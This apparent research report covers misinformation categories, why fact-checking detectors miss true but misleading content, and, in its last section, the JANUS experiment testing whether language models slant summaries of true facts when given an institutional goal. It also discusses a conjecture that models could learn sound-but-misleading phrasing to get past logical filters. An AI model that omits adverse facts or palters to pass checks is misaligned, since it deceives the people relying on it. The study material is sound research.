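# Information disorder and AI-generated content: how detectors handle true material that misleads or harms

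## The three categories and what detectors measure

Information disorder is an umbrella term for false, misleading or harmful information that people share, mostly online. Researchers sort it by whether the content is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. Misinformation is false or misleading content shared without intent to harm, like an outdated crime statistic that a neighbour reposts in good faith. Disinformation is false or misleading content shared to deceive or harm, like a fake review that a restaurant owner writes about a competitor. Malinformation is genuine information shared to cause harm. Doxxing, such as posting an ex-partner's home address and phone number, is a common case. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Information Disorder* (2022), a chart from a Washington think tank, includes outdated statistics, fake reviews and doxxing among its examples.

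Most software that looks for bad content either checks whether the claims in a text are false or estimates whether a machine wrote it. A leaked email or a carefully cropped quotation can pass both checks, because every word may be true and written by a human. We need evidence to tell whether detectors miss such material in practice and whether generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) has made it more common, but that evidence is hard to interpret until the terms are defined.

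### Where the terms came from

Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) proposed the three categories in *Information Disorder*, a report that the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights body, published in October 2017. Claire Wardle was then running First Draft, a nonprofit that helped journalists deal with false material online. Hossein Derakhshan is an Iranian-Canadian writer who had spent six years in prison in Iran over his writings and web activities.

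*Information Disorder* came out the year after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump won the US presidency, when people wanted simple explanations. Craig Silverman of BuzzFeed News had found that the 20 best-performing false election stories drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook in the last three months of the US campaign, compared with about 7.4 million for the 20 best-performing stories from 19 major news sites. People usually called all this "fake news", but Wardle and Derakhshan refused to use the term because they thought it far too vague. A review of 34 academic articles had found it applied to satire, parody, fabrication, manipulation, advertising and propaganda. Politicians had also begun to use it against news organisations whose coverage they disliked. Wardle and Derakhshan thought months of reports and conferences had yielded "little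 other than funding opportunities", and they blamed loose definitions.

Their replacement classifies messages by falseness and harm, where harm depends on the intent of the "agent", their word for whoever creates, produces or distributes the message. Misinformation is false but not intended to harm, disinformation is false and intended to harm, and malinformation is true but intended to harm. *Lawful but Awful* (2025), a law article on online speech, presents the same idea as a two-by-two matrix.

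The 2017 French presidential election included an example of each category. Hoaxers spread disinformation by copying the website of the Belgian newspaper Le Soir and adding a false article about Saudi Arabia funding the candidate Emmanuel Macron. After the attack on the Champs-Élysées that April, people spread misinformation by passing on a rumour that a second policeman had died, most of them trying to be helpful. On the Friday before the run-off vote, someone leaked Macron's emails minutes before the French media blackout began. Wardle and Derakhshan treat the emails as real and the leak as malinformation, though they note that Macron's campaign allegedly planted some false material to reduce the impact of any leak.

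The category depends partly on the intent of the person sharing, so the same item can change category as it is shared. For example, a hoax that its maker posts as disinformation becomes misinformation when someone who believes it forwards it.

Wardle and Derakhshan named malinformation but gave it little attention. They wrote that false content was their main concern, and that leaks, harassment and hate speech raised too many separate issues to cover as well. They also wrote that machines were "poor at creating" disinformation and useful mainly for spreading it. That remark is now outdated. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of how countries regulate false information, describes AI as making such content easier and faster to create, and easier to target.

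### Wardle's seven types of content

Eight months before the report, Wardle had sorted problematic content differently, by technique. Her list, published in First Draft's *Fake news. It's complicated*, used a scale that "loosely measures the intent to deceive". Most of the examples here come from her later guide, *Understanding Information disorder*, also published by First Draft.

1. Satire or parody: the French joke site Le Gorafi "reported" that Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands. Partisan Facebook pages took it up as news, with footage of him wiping his hands on a factory visit.
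2. False connection: a sensational headline sits on top of an article that doesn't bear it out.
3. Misleading content: a writer quotes half a sentence, crops a photo or picks the one statistic that suits the argument.
4. False context: in 2018 a Facebook post passed off a photograph of Syrian refugees on the Greek island of Lesbos, from 2015, as a picture of the migrant "caravan" then travelling towards the United States.
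5. Imposter content: an image with the BBC's logo told British voters in 2017 that polling ran over two days and that the right day depended on their party.
6. Manipulated content: in May 2019 someone slowed down a genuine video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she sounded drunk.
7. Fabricated content: a hoax site invented the 2016 story that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump.

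Misleading content, false context and manipulated content all start from something genuine. Wardle wrote in *The Age of Information Disorder* that she and her colleagues saw false context more often than any other type, though she gave no count.

### Where the diagram puts true content

The 2017 report joins the types to the categories in a diagram of two overlapping circles, one for falseness and one for intent to harm. Misinformation sits in the falseness circle alone, malinformation in the harm circle alone, and disinformation in the overlap. *RMDM* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a Vietnamese fake-news dataset, spells out Wardle's scheme. It lists false connection and misleading content under misinformation; false context and imposter, manipulated and fabricated content under disinformation; and leaks, harassment and hate speech under malinformation. Wardle and Derakhshan,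 however, put only some hate speech and harassment under malinformation, because attackers often use something true about a person, such as their religion, against them.

The original scheme classes recontextualised content, meaning genuine material presented with the wrong time, place, source or story, as disinformation, although readers who remember malinformation as "true but misleading" may expect to find it there. It counts as disinformation because the post as a whole is false. The Lesbos photograph is real, for example, but the post falsely presents the people in it as being on their way to the United States. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) also classes true news in a false narrative as disinformation, because the context is false even when the content is true.

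The placement of content types in the diagram is imprecise, because a type of content doesn't determine anyone's intent. Wardle's guide describes a photo of a child in a cage that caused outrage in the summer of 2018 but came from a staged protest at Dallas City Hall. The person who shared it didn't know that, so she calls it misinformation, although the type is false context. Conversely, misleading content is on the side of the diagram where nobody means harm, but a politician who crops an opponent's quote has rarely done it by accident.

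Some later writers extended malinformation to include facts used out of context. *Foreign Influence Operations and Disinformation*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as "based on fact, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate", and gives the example of a video edited to remove important context. The Bipartisan Policy Center uses the same definition. In her First Draft guide, Wardle wrote that much of the reframed genuine content then in circulation "would fall into this malinformation category", but later in the guide she listed false context among the types of mis- and disinformation. *Lawful but Awful* and *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* stay closer to the original definition and tie malinformation to personal harm. By 2023, Wardle no longer found the whole framework useful, and in *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology,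 she called it "overly simple".

From here on, this report uses malinformation in the strict sense, to mean only genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, such as a leak or the exposure of a private fact. This sense works better for testing detectors because it separates harmful truths from half-truths. A doxxing post can ruin someone's life without misleading any reader, while a half-truth leaves readers with a false belief but may hurt nobody. A detector could miss both for different reasons, and using one word for them would hide that difference.

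Misleading true content makes only true claims but leads a reader to a false conclusion, whatever its author intended. One kind is the half-truth, a true claim that misleads because it leaves out something that would change its meaning. Framing means choosing what to stress and how to word it, so that the same facts suggest a different judgement. An implied claim is something a reader concludes from a text although the text doesn't state it. These can overlap. If someone steals an email and publishes only the most damaging half of a paragraph, the result is both malinformation and a half-truth.

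### Three questions, three kinds of detector

Developers build each detector to determine whether a post's claims are false, whether a machine made the post, or whether the person sharing it means harm.

A veracity detector handles the first by comparing stated claims with evidence. *Multimodal Misinformation Detection in a South African Social Media Environment* (2023) notes that researchers commonly simplify this task to a choice between true and false, with every type of misinformation in one class. A fabricated papal endorsement and a cropped quote then get the same label, if the data includes the cropped quote at all.

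Two different tools address the second question. An AI-text classifier estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it, using patterns such as how predictable each word is given the words before it. A provenance mark travels with the media. It may be a watermark, which is a faint statistical pattern that the generating program builds into the words or pixels. Or it may be a signed record, which is a tamper-evident log of which camera or program made a file and how people edited it afterwards. Neither tool checks whether the content is true, so it should identify an accurate news summary from a chatbot as machine-made, but not a lie that someone typed by hand.

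An intent classifier learns from labelled examples to predict whether a post is hostile. It may use the post's wording, its target or the account's history. Intent is hard even for people to judge, and for that reason the Social Science Research Council suggests that it may be best to speak of disinformation and misinformation together. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, Jason Michael McCann tweeted an old hoax picture of a shark swimming along a flooded highway. He told Silverman that he knew it was fake and had expected his 1,300 followers in Scotland to laugh. A classifier could hardly have identified that intent from the tweet alone.

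Leaks are harder still, because the same emails could be leaked to cause harm or to serve the public good. Wardle told Canadian parliamentarians in October 2018 that leaking private emails to cause harm might be malinformation, and she distinguished this from a whistle-blower's leak for the public good (openparliament.ca, 2018).

Some developers don't try to identify intent. *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (2025) describes a detector that doesn't separate misinformation from disinformation, because doing so would require a tool for inferring motives. Developers who do try need labelled examples, and these can differ greatly from the concept they are meant to represent. Nguyen and colleagues describe their malinformation label as leaked information that deliberately causes harm, but they made their examples by adding judgmental or sarcastic sentences to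 real news snippets. A classifier trained on these examples, none of which is a leak, may become good at detecting sarcasm.

### How a veracity detector works

The typical system runs in three steps.

1. It picks a claim. The software splits a post into statements and keeps the ones that assert a checkable fact, so opinions, questions and jokes drop out. It may rewrite a claim so that it stands alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name.
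2. It retrieves evidence. The software searches an encyclopedia, an archive of fact-checks or the open web for passages that bear on the claim, and ranks them.
3. It assigns a label. A language model compares the claim with the best passages and chooses between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

Wardle illustrates misleading content with a New York Times graphic from August 2018. It compared the number of appeals court judges the Senate had confirmed under Barack Obama (15) and Trump (24), with a picture of a gavel for each president. The gavels were not drawn in proportion to the numbers, which would have made Trump's 1.6 times as big as Obama's. A veracity detector would pick out the claim about 24 judges, find the official record and return "supported". That verdict would be correct for the claim, but the detector would miss the misleading drawing because its first step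 would not have turned the drawing into a claim to check.

The label for the Lesbos photograph depends on what the system checks. If it treats the picture and caption as one claim, and an image search finds the 2015 original, the label should be "refuted". If it reads only the caption, it may find good evidence that a caravan of migrants exists and return "supported".

A veracity detector wouldn't have flagged Macron's emails either. At best, it labels a true leak "supported", which raises no alarm. Private facts are more likely to be labelled "not enough information", which also raises no alarm, since a home address or a private message usually isn't in any archive the software can search.

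An engineer at a large technology company once asked Wardle to define "misleading", and she found she couldn't. She wrote in the First Draft guide that to flag a misleading fragment, a computer would have to understand the original quote, statistic or image, recognise the fragment, and then work out whether the fragment significantly changes the meaning. This is much harder than the three steps above, because the software would have to retrieve something the post leaves out, and the post may contain no hint of what to search for.

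In the same guide, Wardle wrote that people who spread disinformation had learned that reframed genuine content is "less likely to be picked up by AI systems", and that in some cases it is ineligible for fact-checking. Her conjecture is plausible and testable, but she offered no measurements and was writing before today's language models existed.

### Precision, recall and F1

Testers score a detector by running it on items that people have already labelled. Suppose people judge 20 of 100 posts misleading, of which 15 make false claims and five are half-truths. The detector flags 16 posts, of which 12 make false claims and four are harmless.

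Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct: 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of target items that the detector finds: 12 out of 20, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Flagging all 100 posts would give perfect recall, but precision would drop to 0.20 and F1 to 0.33.

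The detector found none of the five half-truths, yet its F1 of 0.67 looks respectable. If the testers had left those five posts out, recall would be 12 out of 15, or 0.80, and F1 would rise to 0.77, though the detector would flag the same posts. A published F1 therefore means little unless readers know what the testers counted as a target.

### Which detector can reach which category

The table lists the categories in rows and the three questions in columns. Misleading true content has its own row because it can be misinformation or disinformation, depending on intent, but gets a different result from a veracity check than a false claim does. "Within reach" means only that the detector addresses the right question, and existing systems may still answer it poorly.

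| | Are the claims false? (veracity detector) | Did a machine make it? (AI-text classifier, provenance mark) | Does the sharer mean harm? (intent classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation with a false claim | Within reach, if evidence exists | Reaches only machine-made items, and can't tell whether they are wrong | Nothing to find, since nobody means harm |
| Disinformation with a false claim | Within reach, including recontextualised content if the system checks picture and caption together | Reaches only machine-made items, and misses human lies | Partly within reach, where wording or account history gives the motive away |
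| Malinformation | Out of reach: the label is "supported" or "not enough information" | Out of reach for a genuine leaked document, though a machine-written post about it may be flagged | Within reach in principle, but a hostile leak and a whistle-blower's leak can look identical |
| Misleading true content | Out of reach, unless the system also checks implied claims | Reaches only machine-made items, and can't tell whether they mislead | Partly within reach when the author is hostile, out of reach when the author is sincere |

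## Arguments about how true statements mislead

Readers infer more from a text than it states, so an author can mislead them without writing anything false. Philosophers, psychologists and media scholars described how this happens long before veracity detectors existed. Their accounts can also be used to prove that some ways of scoring a text will miss the problem, however well the software checks facts.

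### Implicature, paltering and framing

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He observed that people normally cooperate in conversation, so a listener expects a speaker to give as much information as the occasion needs, have grounds for what they say, stay relevant, and be clear and orderly. When a remark seems to fall short of this, the listener looks for a further thought that would make sense of it, which Grice called an implicature.

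Grice's best-known example is a reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader infers that the student's philosophical work is poor, because the teacher knows the work and knows that the reader needs to hear about it, but doesn't mention it. If the work is in fact good, two true statements have misled the reader, and the student loses the job as a result.

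A writer can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The teacher, for example, could have added "and he is a superb philosopher" to the letter without changing anything else in it. An author accused of misleading readers can therefore reply, accurately, that they never stated what readers inferred.

The order of clauses in a sentence can also carry implicatures. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) give this example in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*: "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers conclude that the fight came first, and many conclude that it helped cause the break-up. If John had decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence would still be true, but readers would be wrong about what happened.

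Paltering is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. Suppose a tenant asks whether a flat is damp, and the landlord answers, "We repainted the whole place in March," without mentioning that the paint was meant to cover mould. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), which studied the practice in negotiations, Todd Rogers and colleagues distinguish it from lying, which requires a false statement, and from keeping quiet, because a palterer actively says something. A half-truth can be unintentional, so a journalist who leaves out a crucial figure by mistake has written one without paltering.

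The communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it. In covering a rise in overdose deaths, one newspaper might focus on arrests and drug seizures, and another on waiting lists for treatment. Both reports could be entirely accurate and still lead their readers to want different policies.

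Wording can have this effect without any selection of facts. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same outcomes, described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

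### Why scoring separate claims misses selection

Suppose a veracity detector splits a text T into claims c₁ to cₙ and gives each one a value v, which is 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The score of the text is the share of its claims that are true:

S(T) = [v(c₁) + v(c₂) + … + v(cₙ)] / n

If the detector judges every claim correctly and every claim in T is true, then every v is 1 and S(T) is 1, or 100%. An author can then delete some of the claims, reorder them, or replace them with differently worded true ones, and the score will stay at 100% because it is still an average of 1s.

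Every text made only of true claims therefore gets the same score, so no cut-off on S can separate one that gives readers an accurate picture from one that misleads them. Better search or a stronger language model won't help, because the argument already assumes perfect fact-checking. The argument applies only to wholly true texts. If a text contains a false claim, deleting true claims lowers its score and adding trivial true ones raises it.

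In an invented example, a town closes its high street to cars for a year, and six facts about that year are on record.

Three favour the scheme:

- Road injuries on the high street fell from 12 to 5.
- Café takings rose by 8%.
- Nitrogen dioxide on the street fell by a quarter.

Three count against it:

- Road injuries on the two parallel streets rose from 9 to 17.
- Four of the high street's 30 shops closed.
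- Ambulances took two minutes longer to cross town.

Injuries across the three streets rose from 21 to 22, but a council leaflet that gave only the favourable facts would lead most readers to think the scheme had made the town's roads safer.

An obvious fix is to also measure coverage, the share of the known relevant facts that a text includes. The table gives both scores for the full account, the leaflet and three other versions.

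| Version | Share of claims that are true | Coverage of the six facts |
|---|---|---|
| All six facts, plainly worded | 100% | 100% |
| The three favourable facts only | 100% | 50% |
| All six, with the adverse facts at the bottom of a long article | 100% | 100% |
| All six, in slanted wording | 100% | 100% |
| Both injury figures and the shop closures | 100% | 50% |

Measuring coverage catches the leaflet but misses the long article, even though many readers will stop before they reach the ambulances. It also misses slanted wording, such as "26 of the 30 shops stayed open", which is the same fact as four closures. A detector that flagged low coverage would also flag most honest summaries. For example, the short notice in the last row gives both injury figures and the shop closures, which is what readers need to judge road safety, yet it gets the same 50% as the leaflet.

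Measuring coverage also requires a list of relevant facts, which detectors don't have in practice. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) suggest a modest version of the idea in *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods (techniques such as theorem proving, whose results a second program can check). A system would declare which sources it searches and up to what date, then guarantee that it had considered every qualifying document among them. They consider completeness over the whole web impossible to establish and the wrong target. Readers would know what the system had considered, but someone would still have to decide which facts in those documents a fair account needs.

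### Proof does not help

Some fact-checking systems translate a sentence into a logical formula and test whether it follows from verified facts. A claim that follows from true premises is "sound", and these systems accept it. Chan and colleagues argue that this test, like counting the percentage of supported claims, can still accept statements that mislead, even though it looks much stricter.

One argument starts from a verified fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10%, and applies ordinary rules of logic to it. Because "A" implies "A or B", a system will accept that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up 10%. People who hear this conclude that other countries may well face a rise, which the evidence doesn't support. The system will also accept "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", because in classical logic an "if" statement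 is true whenever its second part is true. Readers usually take such a sentence to mean that a rate cut would prevent the rise. Even "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%" misleads, because it suggests that the rise is uncertain.

It is unclear whether anyone would bother to deceive people this way, since a plain false assertion is easier to write and often more persuasive. Chan and colleagues reply that official announcements and news reports are full of "or" sentences, and that language models could learn to produce sound but misleading claims if doing so got them past a logical filter. Their position paper includes no experiment and no reported case of a model doing this, so the reply remains a conjecture. The high-street leaflet is a more worrying example than the tariffs because it misleads without odd grammar.

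Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as "a real boundary" on what formal methods can deliver. They call soundness a semantic property and misleadingness a pragmatic one. Soundness depends on what sentences mean and whether they follow from the facts, so proving it doesn't settle what people will conclude from them in a particular setting, which determines whether they mislead.

The problem starts earlier, when the software splits a text into claims. Kekatos and colleagues found no criterion in their corpus for when splitting a claim into smaller ones preserves its truth. They add that a split could preserve truth and still lose the implicature. In the example of John's break-up, "John had a fight with Marilyn" and "John decided to break up with her" are both true, but the order of the two statements and the "and" joining them were misleading.

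They think the objection is weaker when a claim is arithmetic, and cite VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against company filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. This is a good result for catching incorrect numbers, but it has little bearing on correct numbers chosen to mislead, and every fact in the council's leaflet is a correct number.

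Engineers can sometimes certify a detector, which means proving that no change within a declared set, such as slight alterations to the pixels, will flip its verdict. But someone can present an authentic photograph of one event as a photograph of another without changing any pixels. Kekatos and colleagues make the same point about a genuine quotation that has lost its qualifying sentence and a real statistic attached to the wrong population. In each case, the item's relationship to the claim and the setting changes, so they argue that a useful guarantee would have to cover the claim, the evidence and the context together. They know of no certification tool that takes all three as input.

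### The whistleblower and the blackmailer

Malinformation needs a separate argument, because a leak can harm someone without misleading anybody.

In a hypothetical case, a company director admits in an internal memo to an affair with a supplier who later won a contract. A whistleblower in the accounts department publishes the memo because the contract was corrupt. In another version, a blackmailer obtains the memo, asks the director for money, is refused and publishes exactly the same text out of spite.

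Any function that takes only the text as input, whether it is a list of banned words or the largest language model in existence, returns the same label for the same text. The blackmailer and the whistleblower publish the same text, so the function must be wrong about one of them, because only the blackmailer's publication is malinformation. Wardle draws this distinction between leaks in her remarks on openparliament.ca, and she bases it entirely on the purpose of the leak.

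This result is stronger than the one about scores, where a better measure might catch at least some of the cases. No measure of the text can identify the cases here, because the information that determines whether a true statement misleads isn't in the text.

However, the argument shows only that a text-only detector can't always be right. It could still be right most of the time. People have far fewer public-spirited reasons to post a stranger's home address than to post a safety report, so a detector that flags home addresses will do much better than chance. A platform can also ban posting home addresses regardless of motive. That may be a sensible rule, but a detector that enforces it is detecting privacy violations rather than malinformation as such.

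The argument also allows for detectors that use more than the text. A whistleblower might go to a regulator first and black out the names of bystanders, while a blackmailer has no reason to do either and may have sent threats beforehand. Such clues would help a detector that had access to them, but it usually won't have access to private threats. The clues are also easy to fake once people know which ones a detector uses, since a blackmailer can black out a few names and write a paragraph about the public interest. And some leakers want both to expose wrongdoing and to ruin a boss they hate, so it's unclear how their leaks should be labeled.

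### Checking what a text implies

A good reply to the argument about scores is that a true text misleads only if it leads readers to believe something false. Once that belief is identified and written down as a claim, it can be checked like any other. This reduces misleadingness to falsity, which veracity detectors can already handle.

In the high-street case this works well. A system reads the three favourable facts and generates the implied claim that the scheme made the town's roads safer. It then searches for the town's injury figures, finds those for the two parallel streets and returns "refuted". Wardle worried that automating this kind of check would require software to find something the post leaves out. The implied claim addresses this by indicating roughly what to search for.

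Chan and colleagues call their version "claim expansion". A language model receives a claim and lists several conclusions that readers would probably draw from it, including ones that don't strictly follow. A logical checker then tests each conclusion against the verified facts, and the original claim's score is the share that pass. For the tariff sentence, "other European countries may face a rise" would fail and lower the score. Engineers normally treat a language model's tendency to reason like a person rather than a logician as a defect, but it is useful here, so Chan and colleagues argue against training such models to conform strictly to formal logic.

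They acknowledge that the model may generate conclusions that are irrelevant or reflect prejudice against minorities. They suggest discounting conclusions for which the model reports low confidence.

Claim expansion can also penalize honest sentences. If the record shows that the US central bank might raise interest rates by half a point, people reasonably conclude that it might not, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. Chan and colleagues use this example to argue against simply adding a second test to soundness, because the combination would reject acceptable inferences, but the same problem affects claim expansion. A system that checks "the bank might raise rates" would list "the bank might not raise rates" as a likely conclusion, fail to derive it, and mark the original sentence down. The final check would need a looser standard than logical proof, which would make it unclear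 what a pass guarantees.

Another way to find the implied claim is to look at what readers concluded. Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, described how her team does this in the House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Kate Starbird* (2023). Influencers are often careful about what they assert, so the team reads the replies and quote tweets to see how the audience understood a post.

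Her example is from September 2020, when a reporter for The Blaze, a conservative outlet, tweeted a photograph of what he described as thousands of mail-in ballots in a dumpster in Sonoma County, California, and added "Big if true". The photograph was genuine, but it showed empty envelopes from the 2018 election, which officials were allowed to throw away. A veracity detector could have flagged the word "ballots" as false. But readers supplied the larger message themselves, that someone was stealing the 2020 election, and Starbird's team found it in their hashtags and comments. The rumour reached between 25,000 and 45,000 tweets in about a day.

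Judging a post by its audience's reactions replaces a guess about how readers interpret it with evidence. However, the evidence arrives late, because the post must spread before people can react to it. This method also holds authors responsible for any interpretation their followers choose.

Both methods face the problem that readers draw different conclusions from the same statement. A parent may take the high-street leaflet to mean that children can now walk to school safely, a shopkeeper that trade is up, and a cynic that the council has something to hide. The missing facts would undermine only the first two conclusions. A system's designers have to choose whose inferences to check and how many readers must share an inference before it counts. These choices affect the score, but they can't be settled by consulting a record of facts.

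Omissions are a harder problem because an author could always have included more. If the implied claim is narrow, like "injuries fell", a few figures are enough to check it. If it is "the scheme was a success", then rents, noise and bus times might all matter, and two people who agree on every figure can still disagree about success. In the disease experiment, an extreme case, readers of the "200 saved" version had all the numbers, and it's difficult to name any false belief they held. The wording still changed their choice, but there may be no implied claim for a detector to refute.

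Checking implied claims often doesn't help with malinformation. When someone posts an ex-partner's address, readers correctly conclude that the ex-partner lives there. Extracting that claim and checking it would produce a correct verdict of "supported" but would not protect the victim. Checking would help only with leaks that also mislead, such as a selectively quoted email.

### Disputes over the categories

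*False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that research and policy are moving away from sorting content into misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, the three categories assumed so far. The University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute published this evidence summary in May 2026. The UK's Government Office for Science commissioned it, and it draws on 228 reviews and consultation with experts.

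One reason is that intent is hard to establish, though Baird and colleagues don't treat the problem as hopeless. Court cases have documented deliberate deception by the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries in detail, and some researchers argue that inconsistencies between what people say, what they do and what the evidence shows can distinguish disinformation from honest disagreement. But this kind of inquiry requires documents and time that a detector reading a single post doesn't have.

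Another reason is that items change category as people pass them on. Baird and colleagues point out that misinformation can also become disinformation when bots and fake accounts deliberately amplify an honest mistake. A fixed label on the item would be wrong for some of the people who share it.

They also argue that the effects on an audience, and many of the remedies, are often much the same whatever the motive, so policymakers should look first at impact. This approach helps with half-truths, since a careless omission can leave a reader as badly informed as deliberate paltering does. It helps less with leaks. The director in the memo suffers the same embarrassment whether a whistleblower or a blackmailer publishes it, so judging by harm to the director would condemn both. To spare the whistleblower, someone has to weigh that harm against the public benefit, which is no easier to judge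 from the text than motive is.

"Information integrity", a concept gaining ground in place of the categories, concerns the health of the whole information environment. Baird and colleagues list fidelity as one of its pillars, meaning that people understand information as its source intended and encounter it only in its original context. Fidelity covers recontextualised content better than a test of truth does. But fidelity to the source's intention is a poor standard for paltering, because the source intends to mislead, as the landlord did with the tenant.

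Their table of definitions shows how easily misleading true content is overlooked. It defines misinformation as false or inaccurate, disinformation as fabricated or deliberately manipulated, and malinformation as genuine information used to harm. Wartime messaging that "selectively omits unfavourable facts" is the example for a fourth term, propaganda.

### "Malinformation" and unwelcome truths

The most heated dispute is about how officials might use the term "malinformation." If malinformation is true, a government that tries to counter it is trying to counter true speech.

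CISA's broad definition of malinformation, which includes facts used out of context as well as leaks and doxxing, was easy to criticize. Its public leaflet *Disinformation Stops With You* (2023) lists malinformation under the heading "Types of false info" but defines it as "based on fact". The heading contradicts the definition, and a reader could fairly conclude that the agency regarded some facts as false because of how people used them.

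In AllSides' *The Crusade Against 'Malinformation' Explicitly Targets Inconvenient Truths* (2023), a columnist objected to a warning that Facebook had attached to one of their columns. The column said that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention repeatedly exaggerated the evidence for mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. Facebook described it as "missing context" and liable to mislead. The columnist saw the warning as an example of policing malinformation, because nobody had to show that the column was wrong to warn people off it.

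Republicans in Congress accused the government itself of censorship. In the subtitle of *Censorship Laundering* (2023), the record of a hearing that May, the House Committee on Homeland Security accused CISA's parent department of enabling "the silencing of dissent". In June, the House Judiciary Committee interviewed Starbird as part of an investigation into whether the executive branch had "coerced and colluded with companies and other intermediaries to censor speech".

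FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, makes a less partisan version of the case. It grants that floods of disinformation may threaten people's ability to tell truth from falsehood, but warns that an overzealous government response could do more damage than the disinformation. Its example is a disinformation board that the Department of Homeland Security announced in 2022. Comparisons to Orwell's Ministry of Truth spread across social media, and within three weeks the department had paused the board and the board's director had resigned.

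CISA and Starbird defend the agency's work better than they defend the term "malinformation". CISA says it builds protection of free speech, privacy and civil liberties into all its activities against foreign influence. Starbird chaired an outside advisory subcommittee for the agency, and critics alleged that its June 2022 recommendations would have made CISA an arbiter of truth. She told the House Judiciary Committee that this was "absolutely not" accurate. She said CISA's role on questions of fact was to point people to whoever held the authoritative record, such as the county recorder when a rumour spread in Arizona that felt-tip pens spoiled ballots. She also noted that the subcommittee could only advise, and that the agency's director had turned down some of its advice.

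That answer is reasonable for false claims about voting but not for malinformation, because no county recorder can rule on whether a true statement needed more context. Starbird herself called the term "murky" and said she preferred to work with things that can be placed on a scale of truth. She had tried to remove the term from the subcommittee's discussions, but it remained in the subcommittee's name.

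Baird and colleagues defend the vocabulary more firmly. They report that major funders and government departments avoided words like misinformation and disinformation for much of 2025, partly to escape criticism from the new US administration. The experts they consulted feared that dropping established terms could become "a form of advance compliance with authoritarian pressure". They also say some people exploit arguments about definitions to discredit the whole field. However, their examples of terms worth keeping include misinformation and disinformation but not malinformation.

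The critics are right about the broad definition. If an agency classes out-of-context facts as false information, the category has no clear limit, and an official could stretch it to cover an embarrassing truth. The strict definition is less open to this criticism, because people of any politics can recognise that posting someone's address to frighten them is wrong. But applying it still requires a judgement about motive, and a government that wants to suppress a leak has good reason to call the leaker malicious.

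Dropping the word wouldn't remove the difficulty for half-truths. Facebook's warning on the mask column used the phrase "missing context", and any detector of misleading true content has to make a similar judgement about what was left out. If a veracity detector wrongly marks a claim as false, the author can use the record to show the mistake, but an author whose accurate article gets a warning for an omission has to argue about which facts matter. In the high-street case, the council and the shopkeepers would disagree about which facts those are.

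## Experiments on how language models present true facts

Scoring claims separately can't catch slant in a text whose claims are all true, so it matters how readily language models write slanted but true texts, and what it takes to make them do it. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same facts twice, with a different goal each time, and comparing the two texts.

### One set of facts, two goals

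*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) describes a test of this kind built from 160 invented scenarios, 20 in each of eight fields: finance, healthcare, education, law, public policy, media, business and the workplace. In each scenario, someone has to make a decision and an institution wants them to decide a certain way. In one, a 60-year-old is choosing a retirement fund; in another, a family is comparing health insurance plans.

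Each scenario comes with six facts, three in favour of what the institution wants and three against. For the retirement fund, the favourable facts include a return of 8.2% a year over three years, and the unfavourable ones include an 18% fall in its worst year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed all 960 and rewrote the ones that were implausible, repetitive or irrelevant to the decision.

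The model under test receives the six facts as a shuffled, unlabelled list, with a request for a short summary to help the person decide. Only the system message, the operator's standing instruction given before the user's request, changes between the two runs. The neutral version is an instruction to write a summary using only the facts on the list. The other version gives the model a job and a goal. In the insurance scenario, the model is an enrolment specialist, and its programme's goal is for the summary to increase enrolment.

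The second version doesn't tell the model to mislead anyone, and Giannouris and colleagues left out goals that explicitly called for deception. A model could meet the goal honestly by presenting all six facts evenly and then recommending the plan.

The experiment covered 12 configurations. Four were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The other eight were DeepSeek v4 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Together, the configurations produced 3,840 summaries.

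### Five measures of slant

Selection measures whether the model keeps favourable facts more often than adverse ones. For a summary y, the score is:

ψ_sel(y) = |I⁺(y)| / |F⁺| − |I⁻(y)| / |F⁻|

F⁺ is the set of three favourable facts on the list, and F⁻ is the set of three adverse ones. I⁺(y) and I⁻(y) are the facts from each set that appear in the summary. A summary with all six facts scores 1 − 1 = 0. If the model leaves out one adverse fact, the score rises to 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

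Framing measures how the model words the facts it keeps:

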